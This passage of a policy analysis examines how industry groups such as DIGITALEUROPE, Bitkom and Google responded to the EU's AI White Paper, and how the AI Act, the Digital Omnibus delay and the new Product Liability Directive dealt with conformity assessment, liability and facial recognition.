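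The Boeing example supports Belfield and colleagues well, because the American aviation regulator had delegated much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing. The Volkswagen example fits less well, because the company cheated a test that outsiders had designed. It programmed its cars to recognise official emissions tests and emit less during them. That case suggests that independent testers also need to check products in ordinary use, and Belfield and colleagues did also want market surveillance after sale.

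Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) wanted even more checking. Its *Input on the European Commission White Paper "On Artificial Intelligence"* (2020) recommended regular certification of new technologies and their data sets before development and deployment could proceed.

Kak and colleagues agreed with the Commission less than they might seem to, because they wanted to replace conformity assessments with "algorithmic impact assessments". These would help decide whether a system should be used at all, and the people affected would take part. Residents might have good reasons to reject a program that predicts where crime will happen, for example, even if its records were accurate and it passed every technical test. Kak and colleagues also wanted outside researchers and auditors to have access to AI systems, and governments to review the secrecy laws that obstruct them.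 This would have exposed companies to much wider scrutiny than a confidential visit from a notified body.

### How much support there was

The study by Tallberg and colleagues, which analysed 505 submissions, gives the best available measure of support for the mandatory requirements. Businesses supported them less than academic institutions and non-governmental organisations did, with an adjusted score of 4.18 out of 5. A mixed group that included trade unions and public authorities scored highest, at 4.76. Business support was also lower than that of the other groups when the study analysed the six requirements separately, among them data quality and record-keeping, so the gap does not come from a single unpopular requirement.

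Technology respondents scored 4.06 and other businesses 4.22, a difference that chance could easily have produced (p = 0.4). Tallberg and colleagues conclude that the technology sector wanted rules as strict as other businesses did. That is a little too strong, since a modest difference could go undetected in a sample of at most 52 technology respondents. The technology group also seemed less worried about AI, by about 0.4 points, though the evidence for this was weak too.

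The study excluded most respondents from outside the EU, but adding them back gave very similar results. The scale does not measure who should do the checking, which is a more serious limitation for the argument about conformity assessment. A company could give all six requirements a 5 and still insist on assessing itself.

On that question, Tallberg and colleagues rely on written comments. They quote PICUM, which defends the rights of undocumented migrants and wanted "a trusted external actor" to evaluate compliance. They also report that businesses tended to favor more self-regulation. The submissions from Google, Facebook and DIGITALEUROPE fit this description, but the study does not include a count of the companies that agreed with them.

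### What the AI Act requires

Article 10 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, kept the data requirements in a softer form. Training data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's purpose. Companies must look for biases that could harm people or lead to discrimination. They must also consider the setting in which the system will work, as far as its purpose requires. The article therefore covers both of DIGITALEUROPE's examples but sets different requirements for each.

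Article 10(5) of the AI Act lets companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under a list of safeguards. The Act also requires companies to document where their data came from and how they selected it, along with the computing resources they used, which Belfield and colleagues had asked for in 2020.

Article 43 determines who does the checking:

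| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices | An outside body, through the procedure in the product's own law |
| Biometric systems | The company, if it has fully applied the relevant official standards and chooses this route; otherwise a notified body |
| The other seven areas of Annex III, such as employment and education | The company itself |

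The Act calls an assessment done by the company itself "internal control". The company checks its quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that its development process matches the documents. Internal control therefore covers processes, which interested DIGITALEUROPE, but the company still has to assess each system. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Changes that the company planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial, so the grid program could keep adjusting itself within limits set in advance.

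Under the AI Act, if a notified body rejects a system because of its training data, the company must retrain the system before applying again, but the Act doesn't specify where the retraining must take place.

Industry came much closer to what it wanted on who checks a system than on the scope of the law. A company that sells CV-screening software can assess its own product, as Google and Facebook had suggested, although the requirements it checks against are binding. The Act's preamble justifies this on the grounds that certifiers have limited experience outside product safety and that the risks are different in nature. This reasoning resembles Microsoft's argument for separate regimes. The arrangement is provisional, since the preamble limits outside assessment "at least in an initial phase".

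### The 2025 requests and the delay

The companies were still unhappy with the result. In October 2025, Meta (2025), formerly Facebook, complained about the accumulation and complexity of EU digital law. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital simplification package* (2025), published that June, proposed that high-risk duties not apply until 12 months after the technical standards for meeting them came out. It also proposed phasing in AI requirements for products such as machinery and medical devices through the laws for those products, instead of applying them alongside those laws.

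Its best evidence concerned a shortage of assessors. Only about 20 of the 44 notified bodies for medical devices planned to seek authorisation under the AI Act, according to their trade association. This was a concrete reason to expect queues, whereas the warnings about delay in 2020 had been mostly predictions.

DIGITALEUROPE also wanted to loosen Article 10(5) so that companies could use sensitive data when "necessary" instead of "strictly necessary" and keep it after correcting a bias. There is a case for keeping some data, because bias can appear after a system goes into use, but companies would then hold sensitive information about people for longer. Other requests are harder to reconcile with industry's 2020 argument that enforcement after launch made self-assessment acceptable. DIGITALEUROPE now wanted to abolish the public register of high-risk systems and stop authorities from demanding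 source code, citing security risks. Authorities could still have requested documents, but they would have had fewer ways to find out which ones to request.

The EU granted a delay through the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it moved the high-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and moved those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

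These dates are fixed, whereas DIGITALEUROPE had asked for a start date that depended on when the standards were ready. The practical difference may be small for the Annex III uses. DIGITALEUROPE reported internal estimates from the group drafting the standards, which suggested that the full set might not be ready before December 2026, and twelve months after that is December 2027. If the standards take longer, companies will have less time to adapt than DIGITALEUROPE wanted.

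The delay probably also exempts more systems, because the Act does not cover most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. Belfield and colleagues had opposed such an exemption, arguing that a system in a high-risk area should have to meet the requirements regardless of when it went on sale.

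## Existing law, liability and voluntary measures

EU law is largely technology-neutral, meaning that it rarely mentions particular technologies. For example, an employer who rejects applicants because of their sex breaks the law whether a manager or a program made the choice. Much of industry argued that regulators should start from existing rules, look for specific problems they don't address, and fill those gaps instead of writing a general law on AI.

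### How much new law was needed

Bitkom was the most sceptical. It saw no need in principle for AI-specific regulation and wanted a detailed legal review first, to find any "blank spots" in EU law and national rules that obstructed the single market. If the review found a problem, Bitkom wanted rules for that sector or topic. It also doubted the Commission's claim that a lack of trust was holding AI back. It thought cost and legal uncertainty, including about the GDPR, were more likely reasons why only 6% of German companies with more than 20 employees used AI.

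Bitkom considered the GDPR sufficient to close potential gaps involving personal data. Even if the GDPR protects people well, companies that find it confusing need more than an assurance that it already covers AI. Bitkom was less absolute in its detailed comments, where it supported human oversight of high-risk uses.

Google said in its submission that many existing rules were broad enough to cover AI, but that it was worth checking for gaps "in the context of specific concrete problems" (quoted in Foo, 2020). It wanted to fill any gaps with practical, principles-based rules that built on existing legislation.

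Microsoft also wanted to rely on existing law as far as possible, but Klynge added that the EU should adopt new laws where they were needed. The only one Klynge suggested was the fallback duty to disclose a system's limits and risks. Bitkom thought companies often supplied this information already, especially to business customers.

Science|Business reported that 42% of all respondents to the Commission's questionnaire wanted a new regulatory framework, 33% thought changes to existing legislation could deal with the problem, and 3% considered current law sufficient. The other 22% chose none of these.

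These figures cover all respondents, so they don't show what industry wanted, but they roughly limit how many companies can have been content with existing law. Three per cent of about 1,200 replies is 36, and even if all 36 came from the 201 identifiable businesses, that would be less than a fifth of those businesses. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) says that a majority of businesses agreed that legislative gaps existed or that new legislation was needed, though the majority was smaller than in other groups.

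Respondents could agree that existing law had gaps without wanting an AI law. Google's position fits the 33% answer best. Bitkom could also have chosen that answer, since it accepted sector-specific rules where someone had shown a need. Microsoft could reasonably have chosen either the 33% or the 42% answer.

### Medical devices and recruitment

Medical device law was industry's best example of existing rules that could handle AI. The EU's Medical Device Regulation classifies software by the harm it could do. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa, but it falls in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously damage someone's health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Besides passing an outside review, the manufacturer must run a quality management system, for which it can follow detailed European standards. If the manufacturer later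 changes the product, official guidance helps it decide whether the change is significant.

A program that looks for tumours fits this system well. DIGITALEUROPE wanted the medical regulators to stay in charge of such products, but admitted that authorities and manufacturers needed more guidance on self-learning systems. DIGITALEUROPE (2021) warned in August 2021 that some requirements in the draft AI Act might conflict with medical device law, which would raise costs for hospitals and manufacturers.

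The medical device example is less helpful to the argument that existing law was enough. The Medical Device Regulation dates from 2017, and most of it did not apply until May 2021, almost a year after the consultation closed. It added the rule that sorts software into classes. Medical device law could cover AI partly because legislators had recently rewritten it with software in mind. That supports Google's case for updating sector laws more than Bitkom's doubts about whether new rules were needed.

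Google's *Recommendations for Regulating AI*, a general policy paper, extends the approach to other sectors. It points out that there is no single law for all of mathematics or biology, and suggests that energy regulators, for example, should evaluate AI in power generation and distribution.

Recruitment has no equivalent regulator. Discrimination law and the GDPR both apply to a program that screens CVs, and Bitkom asked how they were insufficient.

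EU law already prohibited discrimination in hiring, so any gap was in applicants' ability to detect and prove it. A rejected applicant might not know that a program had scored their CV, and couldn't see how it had scored everyone else's. No rule specific to such programs required developers to keep test results. Google's proposed guidance would have improved practice at careful companies, but it would have given applicants little to use in a complaint against a company that was careless.

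A short law on hiring software could have fixed this without a general AI Act, and would have been consistent with what Bitkom and Google said they wanted. But education, credit and welfare benefits raise similar problems, and the EU would have needed a law or an amendment for each. The European Commission considered this sector-by-sector approach in its impact assessment but preferred one law for high-risk uses across sectors, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest.

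### Who pays when AI causes harm

The EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985 made producers strictly liable for defective products. An injured person had to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the producer was at fault.

AI made the Product Liability Directive harder to apply, because it was unclear whether software sold on its own counted as a product, and proving a defect in an opaque system could require data that only the producer had. In the report published alongside the White Paper, the Commission asked whether to clarify the Directive, ease the burden of proof, and introduce strict liability for those who operate especially risky AI, much as many countries do for cars and aircraft.

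DIGITALEUROPE saw "little to no gaps" in the rules on safety and liability. It considered the Product Liability Directive's survival for over 30 years a sign of strength and wanted no changes without real cases in which it had failed, but it accepted a clarification that software built into a product is part of that product. The request for real cases was reasonable, but there might be few lawsuits either because the law works well or because victims can't prove enough to sue.

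DIGITALEUROPE wanted the burden of proof to stay with claimants. It suggested that where the technology made proof unreasonably hard, courts could require the producer to show that it had complied with the applicable safety and responsible-AI rules. This would mainly help people injured by a producer that had broken those rules, whereas under strict liability a producer can owe compensation even if it was careful.

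It would have allowed new strict liability only for harm to "life or limb" in public spaces, where the people involved usually have no contract with each other. This would cover a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot but not a patient injured by a surgical robot, although the patient's injury could be just as bad and the patient may know no more about the machine than the pedestrian.

Bitkom rejected any additional liability regime for AI. CCIA told the Commission that strict liability would have "a chilling effect on innovation", according to Tallberg and colleagues. Google asked the Commission to keep the current framework. Rappler quotes its warning that "a dramatic and unprecedented expansion" of liability would hold back innovation and harm small European companies most.

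Google's *Consultation on the inception impact assessment for adapting liability rules*, written after the Commission had proposed the AI Act, gives the company's reasons in more detail. It argues that developers test their software, but decades of effort have not eliminated bugs. Strict liability for any bug could therefore stop companies from releasing almost any software in Europe. One bad line of code on millions of devices could lead to millions of claims. And if liability extended beyond physical harm, a student whose program crashed and lost a term paper might sue for an extra year of study.

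The point about bugs overstates the risk. The 1985 Directive made producers liable only if a flaw made the product less safe than people were entitled to expect and caused certain kinds of damage, and most bugs do neither. Google's point about the term paper is stronger and is a good reason to limit the types of damage covered. As a compromise, Google proposed treating software as a "quasi-product" if people use it like a product and it could cause physical damage.

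The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) argued in a later consultation that physical products should be treated more strictly than software because companies can't repair them remotely and software can't physically act on anyone. But software can control a car's brakes, and a program that misses a tumour can seriously harm a patient without physical contact.

BEUC disagreed with industry about whether existing law was adequate and how urgently it needed to change. It accepted that data protection and consumer law already applied to some AI, but called the existing framework "not fit for purpose". It wanted the Product Liability Directive thoroughly revised so consumers could get compensation when digital products went wrong. It also wanted to modernise the General Product Safety Directive, which DIGITALEUROPE had cited as already covering AI.

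The questionnaire answers show a similar split. Tallberg and colleagues estimate that NGOs rated the concern that AI would make it harder for victims to get compensation at about 4.5 out of 5, academic institutions at 4.1 and business at 3.6. NGOs and business differed more on this than on any of the study's other five concerns. Yet business rated "clear liability and safety rules" highest of the six possible requirements, at about 4.4, perhaps because it wanted clarity more than stricter rules.

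### The new liability law

Industry continued to object to new liability rules after the consultation. In January 2022, AmCham EU's *Civil liability* (2022) opposed any legislative change on liability for AI. The Commission proposed two liability laws that September.

One of the proposals became Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which replaces the 1985 Directive for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems and cloud software, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. BusinessEurope had suggested that only high-risk AI systems should remain under strict liability, but the new Directive has no such limit.

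Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the producer to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the producer fails to do so. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The producer can rebut these presumptions. This is fairly close to what Google had said it could accept, which was to change the burden of proof only where an AI system's properties created an unreasonable obstacle.

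BusinessEurope also wanted the Directive to keep covering only physical and property damage. The legislators added medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. But discrimination and breaches of privacy do not create liability on their own, so a job applicant rejected by a biased program cannot claim compensation for that under the Directive.

The AI Liability Directive, the Commission's other proposal, might have helped that applicant. For fault-based claims under national law, it would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it. The EU has also not introduced general strict liability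 for AI operators. Industry failed to keep software out of product liability but avoided most of the other changes it had opposed.

### Facial recognition

On facial recognition, DIGITALEUROPE said that the GDPR and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights already applied in full to remote biometric identification. The GDPR often requires users of such systems to assess the risks beforehand, and EU law allows the police to use them only where strictly necessary and with safeguards. Bitkom likewise asked which additional requirements were needed.

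DIGITALEUROPE wanted developers of the technology to explain their systems' limits and reduce bias. It wanted trained people to make any decision that affected someone's rights, such as opening a criminal investigation, and a competent body to oversee surveillance uses. It also encouraged "a broad democratic debate" about government use of the technology in public spaces.

In a passage quoted by Tallberg and colleagues, the migrants' rights group PICUM expressed particular concern about AI in policing and immigration control, and about public services using AI without adequate democratic oversight or evidence that they needed it. The digital rights organisation EDRi had already called for a ban on biometric mass surveillance in May 2020.

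Most of the safeguards DIGITALEUROPE described deal with how an authority uses a facial recognition system it already has. They can reduce false matches and stop an officer from acting on a poor match. They do less to address the objection to cameras checking every face in a square, since even a perfectly accurate system would do that.

The AI Act went beyond existing law on remote biometric identification. It bans the police from using live remote biometric identification in public spaces except for a few purposes, such as finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes. Police normally need permission from a court or an independent authority first. For remote biometric identification more generally, two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities. This requirement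 is a stricter version of DIGITALEUROPE's suggestion.

### Standards, guidance and the label

Industry wanted companies to have some outside direction, preferably through soft law, meaning guidance, standards and codes that influence what companies do but are not binding legislation. DIGITALEUROPE wanted good internal governance, guidance from sector regulators on how existing laws apply to AI, and international standards to cover much of the technical detail.

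Voluntary standards can have legal effects in the EU. For example, a law may require a machine to be safe, while an official European standard specifies how to test it. A manufacturer that follows the standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume it has met the legal requirements the standard covers. DIGITALEUROPE wanted a similar system for AI, with developers helping to write standards for particular sectors. Google's general paper recommended international standards but advised regulators not to pick one set for every purpose.

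This would have helped turn vague words like "transparency" into something a company could test. But many of the standards did not exist yet. Bitkom argued against regulating record-keeping because data had no common naming conventions, formats or version control. Some of the questions are also political, such as how large a difference the law should tolerate between a hiring tool's error rates for men and women, even if engineers can agree on how to measure it.

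The Commission's own voluntary measure, a label for AI that was not high-risk, drew little enthusiasm. DIGITALEUROPE called it premature and said its regulatory value was unclear, though it thought a label might help customers compare products. The White Paper had said little about how the scheme would work, or whether it was meant for consumers or for business buyers, who need different information. If the EU went ahead, DIGITALEUROPE wanted industry to lead, with the Commission supervising.

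Bitkom supported the aim of the voluntary labelling scheme but feared that a variety of labels and certificates would confuse people. It agreed that the requirements should bind companies that joined, provided they could leave again. It also thought that brands would build trust better than a label. That is probably true for Google or Microsoft, but a start-up has no well-known brand to rely on. The European Commission said in its impact assessment that small companies would benefit more than large ones from greater overall trust in AI.

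The Commission considered relying on a voluntary label alone but decided against it. The AI Act instead encourages voluntary codes of conduct for systems that are not high-risk. The maker of a music recommender, for example, can sign up to a code, but there is no EU label for its product.
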